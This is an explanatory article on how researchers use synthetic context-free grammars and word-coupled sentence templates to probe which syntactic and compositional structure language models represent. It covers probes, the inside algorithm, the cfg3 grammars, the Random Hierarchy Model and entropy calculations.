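# Synthetic grammars and formal compositionality as tests of what language models represent

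## What grammars, compositionality and model representations are

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that turns each word into a long list of numbers and revises that list many times before producing an output. People don't design these numbers by hand and can't read them directly. Some researchers want to know whether the numbers reflect the structure of language, such as which words belong together in a phrase. This is hard to test with ordinary text because experts disagree about its structure. One solution is to write a small artificial grammar, generate sentences from it, and examine the numbers inside a model as it processes them. The researchers then know the structure of every sentence.

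### Inside a language model

Text enters a language model as a sequence of tokens, the units of the model's fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole word and sometimes a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model's task is to predict each token from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions gives a probability for a whole text, in the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024):

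P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) is the probability of the third token given the first two. After "I prefer a morning", a good model of English gives "flight" a much higher probability than "prefer". To train the model, developers run it on a large amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its computations, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. This first, general training is called pretraining. Nobody has to label the nouns or mark the phrases in the text. If the model learns grammar, it does so because grammar helps it predict the next token.

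The computation runs through a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) for each token, and every layer then adds something to it. A layer has two parts: attention, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the step from one layer to the next in this way, with some details of scaling left out:

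vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ − 1 + output of attention + output of MLP

The running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Each layer only adds to the vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything added so far. Information about the input can therefore persist through many layers even if none of them uses it.

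A representation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. The small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that many experiments still copy, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector. A sentence of ten tokens therefore yields 120 representations, and a researcher has to choose which to examine. In a left-to-right model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the representation of "prefer" in "I prefer a morning flight" would be the same if the sentence had ended in "tea". Only the final token can draw on the whole sentence. For this reason, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, use the last token's vector to represent each sentence. This also gives them one vector per sentence when sentences differ slightly in token count.

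The last token's vector can draw on the whole sentence but does not necessarily summarize it, because the vector also has to help predict what comes next, and that may require only part of the preceding text. For questions about a phrase in the middle of a text, the vector at the phrase's last token can be a better one to examine.

### A grammar and a tree

A grammar, for these purposes, is a list of rules for rewriting symbols. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, derive the sentence "I prefer a morning flight" from a miniature grammar of English. With the abbreviations spelled out, it needs these rules, plus a word list for each part of speech:

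- sentence → noun phrase, verb phrase
- noun phrase → pronoun
- noun phrase → determiner, nominal
- verb phrase → verb, noun phrase
- nominal → nominal, noun
- nominal → noun

A "nominal" is a noun together with any nouns stacked in front of it. Generation starts from the symbol "sentence" and replaces it with "noun phrase, verb phrase". The noun phrase becomes a pronoun, and the pronoun becomes "I". The verb phrase becomes a verb and a second noun phrase, and so on until only words remain. Symbols such as "noun phrase", which never appear in the finished text, are nonterminals. The grammar is context-free because a rule may rewrite its symbol whatever stands to the left or right of it. The record of which rules produced the string is the derivation tree:

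```
sentence
├── noun phrase
│   └── pronoun: I
└── verb phrase
    ├── verb: prefer
    └── noun phrase
        ├── determiner: a
        └── nominal
            ├── nominal
            │   └── noun: morning
            └── noun: flight
```

In this tree, "morning" and "flight" form a unit, but no unit contains just "prefer" and "a", even though they are also neighbours. The string of five words doesn't mark this difference, so a model that receives only the string would have to infer the grouping. Synthetic grammars allow researchers to ask whether a model does so.

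### Compositionality

Grouping affects meaning. In "old men and women", the women are old if "men and women" forms a unit, and may be any age if "old men" does. Philosophers and linguists generalise from such cases to compositionality, the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes it as a fundamental presupposition of most current work on meaning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates it with "the kitten sleeps quietly". The meanings of "the" and "kitten" combine into the meaning of the subject, those of "sleeps" and "quietly" into the meaning of the verb phrase, and these two into the meaning of the sentence.

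The main argument for the principle of compositionality is that people understand sentences they have never encountered. Someone who knows what "the kitten sleeps" means and what a puppy is can understand "the puppy sleeps". Idioms are the usual counterexample, since knowing "pull" and "strings" is not enough to work out that pulling strings means using one's influence. But even this idiom seems partly compositional, because people also say "pull legal strings", where "legal" seems to modify "strings" in the ordinary way.

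The principle is too loose to use as a measure. It doesn't specify what counts as a part (is "a lot of" one part or three?), and it concerns meaning, which some artificial languages lack. Experimenters therefore use narrower definitions. Some concern how parts map to wholes, and others how briefly a set of expressions can be described. Lee and colleagues apply the term "compositionality" to a whole collection of sentences and ask how freely its words combine.

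### Why natural text makes a poor test

Models can also be tested on ordinary English, for which large collections of trees exist, but when a model's representations fail to match one of these trees, the tree may be wrong. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the makers of such collections generally run a parser, a program that assigns trees to sentences, and then have linguists correct the result by hand. The corrected tree is still a judgement. Linguists test whether a string of words is a unit by checking, for example, whether it can move to the front of the sentence, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the range and significance of such tests depend on one's background theory of syntax. Some linguists reject the idea of building blocks altogether and start from half-fixed patterns such as "X takes Y for granted".

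A match is also hard to interpret, because many features of natural text vary together. Word frequency correlates with part of speech, as Barez and colleagues point out, so a method that seems to find nouns in a model's activations may be responding to how common the words are. Sentences with an embedded clause tend to be longer. Syntax often varies with topic too, since recipes are full of commands and contracts are full of conditions.

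There is no dispute about the syntax of an artificial language, because its makers stipulate it. They can also hold length and vocabulary fixed. However, two different grammars can generate the same strings while assigning them different trees, a relation that Jurafsky and Martin call weak equivalence. A model could therefore produce flawless strings from a grammar without representing anything like the experimenter's trees, which is a good reason to examine its representations as well as its output.

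### The controlled comparison

The basic experiment needs two corpora (collections of text) that differ in one known property. The researcher states in advance how the model's representations should differ if they reflect that property, runs the model on both corpora, and compares the representations.

Lee and colleagues filled the slots of a fixed sentence pattern from lists of fifty words each. In one corpus they chose every word independently. In others they tied neighbouring words together, so that a given adjective, for example, always appeared with the same noun. This reduced the number of independent choices per sentence but left sentence length, word order and the frequency of each word unchanged. They predicted that representations of sentences with more independent choices would have a higher intrinsic dimension, meaning that they would vary in more independent directions. Because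 they could generate unlimited text, they were able to draw five samples of 10,000 sentences for each condition and measure how much the results varied by chance.

Changing exactly one property of a corpus is difficult. Tying words together leaves the frequency of single words alone but changes how often each pair of words occurs. A model that tracked word pairs but did not represent phrases or meaning could therefore also show a difference between the corpora. The comparison supports a claim about structure only as far as the researcher can rule out such simpler explanations, usually by adding more corpora. Lee and colleagues add copies of every corpus with the words in each sentence shuffled.

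### Training on the grammar, or only testing with it

Synthetic text can enter an experiment at two points, and the conclusions differ accordingly.

One design trains a new model on the synthetic text and nothing else. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) built grammars that generate strings of up to 729 symbols, drawn from a small set of meaningless ones. They trained models the size of GPT-2 small on these strings, then looked for the derivation trees in the models' representations. They had considered a grammar extracted from real English sentences but found it too easy. Its sentences averaged 28 tokens, their structure was often clear from adjacent words, and a model with about 100,000 parameters could learn it well. Because the researchers know everything the model was trained on, any trees they find in its representations cannot have come from other text. The result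 shows what a transformer can learn from strings alone, but not whether a model trained on books and web pages does anything similar with English.

The other design uses synthetic sentences only to test a model already pretrained on natural text, with no further training. Lee and colleagues take this approach, mainly with the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were pretrained on a mixture of encyclopedia text, books, social media, code and reviews. The findings bear directly on models of natural language, but the researchers control only the test. The model has already seen words like "dog" and "blue" in training, and for two of the other models in the study, Llama and Mistral, the training text is not even public. Generated sentences may also be odd enough that the model processes them differently from ordinary prose. Lee and colleagues guard against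 this by repeating key measurements on natural text cut to the same length of 17 words.

### Present, learned, used

"The model represents syntax" can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence. The weakest claim is that the representations contain information about syntax. A stronger claim is that the model learned this information in training. The strongest is that the model uses it to make predictions.

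The standard tool for showing presence is the probe, a small predictor that a researcher trains on a model's representations while leaving the model itself unchanged. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general recipe. To probe for parts of speech, one collects the representations of many words whose part of speech is known, trains the probe on some of them, and checks its accuracy on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector for each possible answer and picks the highest. More flexible probes reach higher accuracy but bring a risk of their own, since they may memorise their training examples and so reveal little about the model. One check, due to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on random labels as well:

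selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

By this measure, linear probes tended to do well and more complex ones poorly. A probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form the probe cannot extract. A reliable difference between a model's representations of two well-matched corpora also shows, without a probe, that the model carries some trace of whatever separates them.

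A probe can find information in a model that training did not put there. A transformer with random, untrained parameters still passes its input up the residual stream and mixes neighbouring tokens through attention, and a probe can exploit both. On the hardest grammar in their main set, Allen-Zhu and Li's probes identified the nonterminals above each token with 86 to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the level of the tree. On an untrained network the same method reached 45 to 71 per cent, while guessing at random among the three symbols at each level would give 33 per cent. Only the margin over the untrained network is evidence of learning. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, allow a finer version of the same check. Using them, Lee and colleagues found that one of their predicted differences between corpora was there from the start of training,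 so finding it in the finished model was not by itself evidence of learning.

Showing that a model uses information is harder than showing that a probe can find it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the residual stream as rich and redundant compared with the model's output, and later layers may never use what a probe finds there. Belinkov cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who gave every training example the same value of some linguistic property so that it could not help the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's representations.

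To test for use, a researcher has to interfere with the computation. If a linear probe for a yes-or-no property reads it off along a direction w, one can subtract from a representation h the part that lies along w, and let the model carry on from there:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If predictions get worse, the model was probably using the removed information, although removing it may also have damaged something else. If predictions don't change, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A complementary test, activation patching, copies the relevant part of a representation from a sentence that has the property into the processing of one that lacks it, and checks whether the output shifts accordingly. Lee and colleagues used neither kind of intervention, and they list the causal role of the features they measured as an open question.

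## Generating text from context-free grammars

The miniature English grammar in the previous section listed the allowed rewritings but not how often to use each one. To generate a corpus, a researcher also needs probabilities. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) defines a probabilistic context-free grammar as a set of nonterminals, a start symbol, rules, terminals (the symbols that appear in the finished text), and a probability for every rule. The probabilities of all the rules for one nonterminal add up to 1.

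To sample a string, a program rewrites the start symbol step by step, as in the derivation of "I prefer a morning flight", but picks each rule at random according to the rules' probabilities. Each choice is independent of the rest of the string, so the probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of its rules. The program can save the derivation tree with the string.

### A small grammar by hand

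Take a grammar with the start symbol S, two further nonterminals A and B, and the terminals a, b and c. Each nonterminal has two rules, and each rule has probability 1/2:

- S → A B, or S → B A
- A → a b, or A → c c
- B → a b c, or B → b a

Suppose S becomes A B, A becomes "ab" and B becomes "ba". The string is "abba", and its probability is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Every derivation involves three choices between two rules, so there are eight derivations, and each produces a different string: abba, ababc, ccba, ccabc, baab, bacc, abcab and abccc.

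The entropy of the grammar measures how unpredictable its output is, in bits:

H = − Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), summed over all strings x

Eight strings, each with probability 1/8, give an entropy of 3 bits, one for each choice. If S → A B had probability 3/4, the grammar would still generate the same eight strings, but the first choice would contribute only 0.81 bits, for a total of 2.81.

Someone who reads "ab" at the start of a string can't yet tell whether it is a complete A or the first two thirds of a B. This ambiguity is local, because in this grammar the rest of the string always resolves it. Replacing the rule B → b a with B → c a b makes the string "abcab" globally ambiguous. Even when read in full, it can be A followed by B (ab + cab) or B followed by A (abc + ab). Its probability is the sum over these two derivations, 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. The eight derivations now yield only seven strings,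 and the entropy of the strings is 2.75 bits.

### The inside algorithm

Listing every derivation is impossible for a grammar of any size. The inside algorithm, which James Baker published in 1979, finds the probability of a string by working up from short stretches of it to longer ones. The inside probability β_X(i, j) is the probability that the nonterminal X, once fully expanded, yields exactly the tokens from position i to position j. For rules with two symbols on the right, it is

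β_X(i, j) = Σ P(X → Y Z) × β_Y(i, k) × β_Z(k + 1, j)

where the sum runs over all such rules for X and all positions k at which the stretch could split. Rules with three symbols need two split points but otherwise work the same way.

For "abcab" in the revised grammar, A can yield tokens 1 to 2 or tokens 4 to 5, and B can yield tokens 1 to 3 or tokens 3 to 5, each with probability 1/2. One level up,

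β_S(1, 5) = ½ × β_A(1, 2) × β_B(3, 5) + ½ × β_B(1, 3) × β_A(4, 5) = 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4

The algorithm uses dynamic programming, computing the result for each stretch of the string once, storing it, and reusing it for every longer stretch that contains it. The number of possible trees can grow exponentially with the length of the string, but the number of steps grows only with the cube of the length. Replacing addition with "or" and multiplication with "and" makes the same procedure decide whether a string belongs to the language at all.

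A left-to-right model sees only the beginning of a string, so finding the correct next-token probabilities takes a further step. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, obtain them as a ratio:

P(next token is t | prefix) = P(string begins with prefix + t) / P(string begins with prefix)

A method that Stolcke published in 1995 computes both terms without listing the possible completions. In the revised grammar, strings beginning with "ab" have a total probability of 1/2 and those beginning with "abc" a total of 3/8. After "ab", then, the correct probability of "c" is 3/4, and "a" has the remaining 1/4. A perfect model would give exactly these odds. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model is from them. For a model that gave "a" and "c" a probability of 1/2 each, it would be

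¾ log₂(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ log₂(¼ ÷ ½) ≈ 0.19 bits

The divergence is zero only if the model matches the truth. Allen-Zhu and Li average it over all positions in 20,000 sampled strings.

Some models, such as BERT, fill in a blank in the middle of a sentence instead of continuing it. For these, Jumelet and Zuidema derived a formula that also uses outside probabilities. The outside probability α_X(i, i) is the probability of generating all the words around position i with the nonterminal X at that position. The correct probability of a word in the blank is then

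P(wᵢ | all other words) = Σ_X β_X(i, i) × α_X(i, i) / Σ_Y α_Y(i, i)

The surrounding words determine how likely each part of speech is in the blank, and the grammar's word rules determine how likely each word is given the part of speech.

### What the designer can vary

Many synthetic grammars are layered: their symbols are arranged in levels, and each rule rewrites a symbol from one level into symbols from the next. Depth and rule length determine the range of string lengths. If every rule produces two or three symbols, six rounds of rewriting give between 2⁶ = 64 and 3⁶ = 729 tokens. If both rule lengths are equally common, a typical string has about 2.5⁶ ≈ 244 tokens.

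A grammar in which a symbol can reappear beneath itself, as "nominal" does in English, has no such limit, so a derivation might never end. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, cap the depth of the tree at 16 and, just before the cap, allow only rules that produce terminals. This slightly changes the distribution of strings. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, ensure that every nonterminal has at least one rule that produces only terminals, and cut off any derivation that reaches 64 bytes.

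Adding symbols to a grammar tends to make its language easier to learn, because the extra symbols give more clues to the structure. In the English trees that Allen-Zhu and Li examined, an adverb followed directly by an adjective must belong to an adjective phrase, so a parser can group the two immediately. But if each level has only three symbols, the same short sequence can appear under several parents. Allen-Zhu and Li also built two grammars with up to 81 symbols on a level, and models learned them very easily.

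Giving each symbol more rules increases the number of possible strings. It also makes a larger share of short sequences valid expansions of some symbol, which increases local ambiguity. Unequal rule probabilities lower the entropy, as in the example above. If some rules are very rare, a model needs more training and perhaps more parameters to learn them. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore made the rules for each symbol equally likely.

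Researchers can set word frequencies separately from syntax. The grammar generates a string of word classes, and a second step replaces each class with a word drawn from that class's list. Allen-Zhu and Li used this method to make eight corpora from a single grammar with three terminals. The corpora differ in total vocabulary (90 or 300 words), in whether the lists overlap, and in whether the word frequencies are equal.

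Most studies train a model on one grammar, which it can gradually store in its parameters. Cowsik and colleagues instead drew a new grammar for every training sequence of 4,095 bytes. Each grammar had 1 to 8 nonterminals, 2 to 16 terminals and random rule probabilities. A model trained on this data has to work out the rules from each sequence, because it can't rely on having seen them before.

### The cfg3 grammars

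Allen-Zhu and Li designed their cfg3 grammars to be learnable by a transformer but impossible to parse by looking only at neighbouring tokens. The main grammars in this family have seven levels: a root, five levels of three nonterminals each, and three terminals, written 1, 2 and 3. In one of them, the nonterminal 8 can become "1 2", "3 1 1" or "3 3 1", and the nonterminal 9 can become "1 1", "3 3" or "1 2 1". The sequence "1 2" may therefore be a whole 8 or the start of a 9. Similar overlaps at higher levels involve dozens of tokens, so a parser that commits to the first plausible grouping may not run into a contradiction until much later. To parse these grammars reliably, it has to keep track of the alternatives and combine them, as dynamic programming does.

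The five main grammars differ in the number of rules per nonterminal. From easiest to hardest:

| Grammar | Rules per nonterminal | Median string length |
|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 2, with adjacent symbols in a rule always different | 278 |
| cfg3i | 2 | 307 |
| cfg3h | 2 or 3 | 238 |
| cfg3g | 3 | 258 |
| cfg3f | 3 or 4 | 247 |

Entropy fits the ranking better than length does. Allen-Zhu and Li put the entropy at 169 bits for cfg3b and 268 for cfg3f, while strings from the hardest grammar are typically shorter than those from the two easiest. The hardest grammar probably generates more than 2²⁷⁰ different strings, yet a random sequence of similar length has almost no chance of being grammatical.

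The language is also too large for memorisation to explain the models' success. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model on 4.9 billion tokens of freshly sampled text, so there was practically no chance that a test string had occurred in training. On cfg3f, the standard GPT-2 design reached an average KL divergence of 0.0046 from the true next-token probabilities, and a variant that accounts for the distance between tokens reached 0.0004. The models therefore predict well, but these scores don't measure what they store about the tree, which a later section discusses.

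Strings from cfg3 are ambiguous locally but rarely globally, which matters for studying representations because a probe needs one correct answer for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li built another family of grammars that also allowed rules with a single symbol on the right. Many of its strings had several valid trees, and they did not probe models trained on it. For a third family, they kept drawing new grammars until each sample string they checked had only one tree.

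### The Random Hierarchy Model

The cfg3 grammars are hard to analyse mathematically. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced a simpler family, the Random Hierarchy Model, for which much of the analysis is possible with pen and paper. It has five parameters:

- L, the number of levels of rules
- s, the number of symbols on the right of every rule
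- v, the number of symbols on each level below the root
- m, the number of rules for each symbol
- n, the number of possible root symbols, which serve as class labels

A computer draws the rules at random, but no two nonterminals may share an expansion. There are only vˢ possible expansions on a level, so m × v can't exceed vˢ. Without a restriction like this, random rules would typically make the tokens almost independent of one another, and the text would contain very little information about the tree.

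Every string has d = sᴸ tokens, and its tree contains (d − 1)/(s − 1) points at which the generator chooses among m rules. The number of strings for each root symbol is therefore

m^((d − 1)/(s − 1))

With s = 2, L = 3 and m = 3, strings have 8 tokens and trees have 7 choice points, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 strings per class. If there are two classes and v = 3, the grammar generates 4,374 of the 6,561 possible strings. Reducing m to 2 leaves only 256 strings. So m controls how sparse the language is, and its effect compounds over the levels.

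Mathematical analysis is possible because every string has a tree of the same shape. If s = 2, tokens 1 and 2 always share a parent, and so do tokens 3 and 4, so only the symbols at the nodes are unknown. To find the probability of a given token in a given position, for example, one multiplies the rule probabilities along the path from the root and sums over the symbols that could lie on that path. Because the rules are random, such quantities can also be averaged over all grammars with the same parameters. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, use these averages to show that correlations weaken exponentially with distance in the tree, with each extra link on the path between two symbols dividing the expected squared correlation by about m. Researchers can use results like this one to predict how much text a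 network needs to learn each level.

The fixed tree also removes one of the main difficulties of language, working out where phrases begin and end. Parley and colleagues restore it by giving each symbol both two-symbol and three-symbol rules, so that strings vary in length from 2ᴸ to 3ᴸ tokens. No two symbols share an expansion in this version either, but the pair "ab" may now belong to one parent and the triple "abc" to another. If the rules use a fraction f of all possible pairs, the first two symbols of a valid triple also form a valid pair with probability f. Raising f therefore increases ambiguity, from strings that almost always determine the root symbol to strings that can leave it uncertain even for a parser that has every rule. Parley and colleagues use the inside algorithm to calculate this remaining uncertainty, which limits how well any network can identify the root.

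Neither version allows recursion, because each rule leads only to the next level down. Neither has an equivalent of the English rule that stacks nouns, as in "morning flight".

### Grammars estimated from treebanks

Researchers can estimate a grammar from a treebank, a collection of sentences with their parse trees. They count how often each rule occurs and divide by the number of times its left-hand symbol occurs. If 30 per cent of noun phrases consist of a determiner and a noun, the rule that produces them gets probability 0.3. The usual source for English is the Penn Treebank, which includes a large section of parsed Wall Street Journal text.

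Grammars taken from real sentences vary greatly depending on how they are built, and they evidently don't always generate sentences of a realistic length. For their English grammar, Allen-Zhu and Li dropped every rule that occurred fewer than 50 times, which left 156 rules. The resulting grammar has an entropy of about 60 bits per sentence, less than a quarter of that of cfg3f. Veitsman and colleagues kept 2,664 rules, with 26 nonterminals and 22 word classes. Their sentences average about 349 tokens, compared with 28 for Allen-Zhu and Li's English grammar.

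Veitsman and colleagues used 512 arbitrary integers as words, assigning 438 to open classes such as nouns and verbs and 74 to closed classes such as determiners. They generated two corpora from the same grammar, one in which all words in a class are equally likely and one in which word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the pattern in natural text where a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The most common of the 51 numerals accounts for about 22 per cent of numeral uses under Zipf's law and 2 per cent when all numerals are equally likely.

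Jumelet and Zuidema came closer to natural text by using real words and a far larger grammar. They started with 500,000 parser-labelled sentences from books. They then applied a procedure that splits each nonterminal into more specialised versions wherever this makes the sentences more probable, which increased the number of nonterminals from 96 to 718. The finished grammar had 2.5 million rules, most of which produce individual words. They used it to generate 7.5 million sentences and trained several small models on them.

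Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the best score that any model could achieve. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words among which a model is choosing at each step:

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/N), where N is the number of tokens

The true grammar had a perplexity of 183.1 on the generated text, and a small GPT-2-type model reached 192.8, only about 5 per cent higher. Calculating the grammar's perplexity was slow because the grammar was so large, so the comparison uses a sample of 1,100 tokens. Without the true value, 192.8 would have looked poor, since a model of the same type trained on the original book sentences reached 115.0. The model's perplexity was high mostly because the generated text is unpredictable.

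### What these grammars leave out

The gap between 115.0 and 192.8 also indicates how much is lost when a grammar replaces real sentences. The model trained on the originals did better even though it had only a fifteenth as many training sentences. The grammar doesn't reproduce something in the original text that helps a model predict the next word.

Simple context-free grammars capture little of how words influence one another. As Jumelet and Zuidema point out, such a grammar may list "dog" as a noun and "bark" as a verb, but a rule that joins any noun phrase to any verb phrase can't make dogs more likely to bark than cats. Nor can it enforce agreement. With only one symbol for noun phrases and one for verb phrases, the grammar allows "the dogs barks" as well as "the dogs bark". Someone writing a grammar can create singular and plural versions of both symbols, but each further distinction,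 such as person or animacy, multiplies the number of symbols again. Splitting nonterminals automatically has a similar effect and recovers some of this information. Sequences of two or more words had more natural frequencies in Jumelet and Zuidema's corpus, generated from a split grammar, than in one from an unsplit grammar.

The frequencies of single words are much easier to reproduce. Jumelet and Zuidema's generated text follows Zipf's law with almost the same parameters as the original, and Veitsman and colleagues obtained a Zipfian vocabulary by sampling words from a Zipfian distribution. Natural word frequencies are hardly relevant to cfg3 and the Random Hierarchy Model, because their symbols don't stand for words.

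Most of these corpora have no meaning. The integers used by Veitsman and colleagues and the 1s, 2s and 3s of cfg3 refer to nothing. Even when the vocabulary is English, the generator draws each sentence independently of the one before, so the text has no topic and contains no facts. A model can learn from it which arrangements of words are likely, but not what the words are about.

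## Sentence templates with coupled words

Strings of 1s, 2s and 3s make no use of what a pretrained model has learned about English. Lee and colleagues therefore tested such models on meaningful text, using a sentence template, which is a fixed sequence of word classes with a list of words for each. A template is about the simplest grammar possible, with one rule for the whole sentence and a set of word rules for each slot. Every sentence therefore has the same derivation tree, and only the words differ.

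### The template

The longest template produces sentences of 17 words. The slots are in brackets:

```
The   [quality] [nationality] [job]
      [action]
the   [size] [texture] [colour] [animal]
then  [action]
the   [size] [quality] [nationality] [job]
```

A sentence of this form is "The admirable French nurse pets the small woolly brown dog then feeds the tall reliable Thai chemist." The four words outside the brackets never change. Each slot has its own list of 50 words, even where two slots share a label. For example, "nurse" and "plumber" are on the first job list, and "chemist" and "surgeon" are on the second. Lee and colleagues put the adjectives in an order that sounds natural in English and chose verbs to suit their objects, so an animal can follow "pets" but not "types". They count 12 slots, but the template they print has 13, all of which are needed to make a 17-word sentence.

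With 12 slots there are 50¹² possible sentences, or about 2.4 × 10²⁰, far more than the number of words in any training corpus. A given sentence is therefore very unlikely to appear in a model's training data, so the model has to work out its meaning from the words. Lee and colleagues couldn't check this directly, because at the time there was no way to search the Pile, the collection of text on which the Pythia models were trained. The argument applies only to whole sentences, since short phrases such as "small brown dog" probably appear many times in the training data.

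### Tying neighbouring words together

The coupling factor k sets how many neighbouring slots share a single random choice. To generate a sentence, a program takes these steps:

1. Divide the slots, in order, into blocks of k neighbours.
2. For each block, draw a number from 1 to 50 at random.
3. Fill every slot in the block with the word that has this number on the slot's own list.
4. Add the fixed words.

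If k = 1, every slot is a separate block and all the words are independent. If k = 3 and the quality list begins "strong, calm", the nationality list "Thai, French" and the job list "doctor, baker", then the number 1 gives "strong Thai doctor" and the number 2 gives "calm French baker". Lee and colleagues give the example that "strong Thai doctor" can occur in the coupled corpus but "strong French doctor" cannot. (The example is schematic, since "strong" is not on their printed lists.) The pairing depends on the order of the words in the lists, not on their meaning.

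The degrees of freedom of a sentence are the number of independent choices made in generating it. A template with l slots has l/k of them, and each is a choice among 50 equally likely options, worth log₂ 50 ≈ 5.64 bits. So

number of possible sentences = 50^(l/k)

entropy per sentence = (l/k) × log₂ 50

For 12 slots, this gives:

| k | Independent choices | Possible sentences | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
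| 1 | 12 | 50¹² ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 67.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 50⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 33.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 50⁴ = 6,250,000 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 50³ = 125,000 | 16.9 |

The corpora differ enormously in size, but each sample contains 10,000 sentences. At k = 1 or k = 2, a sample will almost certainly contain no repeated sentences. At k = 4, if the program draws each sentence independently, about 390 of the 10,000 will repeat an earlier one. A model computes identical representations for identical sentences, so the k = 4 sample has slightly fewer distinct points to measure.

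### What coupling changes

Coupling does not change sentence length, word order or word frequencies. For any value of k, each word fills its slot in one sentence out of 50, or about 200 times in a sample.

Raising k changes which words occur together. At k = 1 the first two slots, quality and nationality, can hold any of 2,500 word pairs, and each pair turns up about four times in a sample. At k = 2 they can hold only 50 pairs, and each turns up about 200 times. Two random sentences agree in 0.24 slots on average at every k, but as k rises this overlap is concentrated in fewer sentence pairs. At k = 1 about 22 per cent of sentence pairs agree in at least one slot, usually just one, while at k = 4 only about 6 per cent do, and those agree in at least four.

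The coupling can't be detected from a single sentence, because every sentence in the k = 4 corpus could also have come up at k = 1. A pretrained model that processes a sentence alone, with no further training, computes the same representations whichever corpus the sentence came from. Any difference in representations between the corpora must therefore come from which sentences each contains. Even an untrained network can give less varied representations to less varied input, which helps explain why Lee and colleagues found the effect of k even at the start of training.

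The blocks also don't always match phrases. At k = 3, counting from the left, the first block is a noun phrase without its article, such as "strong Thai doctor". The second contains the verb and the animal's size and texture, while the third contains the animal's colour and species and the next verb. At k = 4, the second block covers the animal's whole description. Raising k therefore changes both the number of choices and how well the ties fit the sentence's grammar.

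A further difficulty is that every list in the corpora that Lee and colleagues built has the same length, so the number of independent choices and the entropy always fall together. A corpus with seven words per slot and no coupling could separate them. It would keep the template's 12 independent choices but generate 7¹² ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰ sentences, nearly as many as the 50-word lists generate at k = 2, where there are six choices. If a model's representations varied in more directions for the seven-word corpus, that would be evidence that the number of choices matters independently of entropy. The comparison would be imperfect, though, because the vocabulary would also be smaller.

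The number of choices also does not predict a particular number of dimensions. A model may represent a choice among 50 nationalities along many directions, because nationalities can differ in many ways. Lee and colleagues therefore predicted only how the corpora would rank in intrinsic dimension. In the trained models, the intrinsic dimensions for k = 1 and k = 4 differed by about 25, although the number of choices per sentence differed by only nine.

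### Shorter templates

To find out how sentence length affects the representations, Lee and colleagues built similar templates for sentences of 5, 8, 11 and 15 words, with 3, 6, 9 and 11 slots respectively. Without coupling, the 5-word template generates 125,000 sentences and the 15-word template about 4.9 × 10¹⁸.

Longer templates have more slots as well as more words, so comparing uncoupled corpora can't separate the effect of length from that of the number of choices. Coupling allows this separation for some pairs of corpora. For example, the 8-word template at k = 1 and the 17-word template at k = 2 both have six independent choices and 50⁶ possible sentences, so a difference between the two corpora can't be due to either number. The 5-word template at k = 1 and the 17-word template at k = 4 likewise match, with three choices each.

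The formula l/k doesn't always give a whole number of choices. With 9 slots and k = 2 it gives 4.5, so one block has to be shorter than the rest. Lee and colleagues considered the 5-word template too short for coupling and used it only to compare coherent with shuffled text.

### Compositionality as a property of a whole language

Lee and colleagues treat compositionality as a property of a whole corpus, which is higher when its sentences involve more independent choices. Sathe, Fedorenko and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Language use is only sparsely compositional*, call this kind of property system-level compositionality, the degree to which a language uses the combinations available to it. They distinguish it from phrase-level compositionality, the extent to which the meaning of a phrase comes from the meanings of its parts.

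Their measure is the joint entropy of the words that combine. For adjectives A and nouns N,

H(A, N) = H(A) + H(N) − I(A; N)

H(A) and H(N) are the entropies of the adjectives and nouns taken separately. The mutual information I(A; N) is the average number of bits that one word gives about the other. Fixed word frequencies fix H(A) and H(N), so the joint entropy is then highest when I(A; N) is zero, that is, when adjectives and nouns combine at random. Sathe and colleagues therefore treat mutual information as a measure of unused compositionality.

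Two neighbouring slots in the template are either independent or determine each other completely. If they belong to different blocks, their mutual information is zero and their joint entropy is 11.3 bits. If they belong to the same block, their mutual information and joint entropy are both 5.64 bits.

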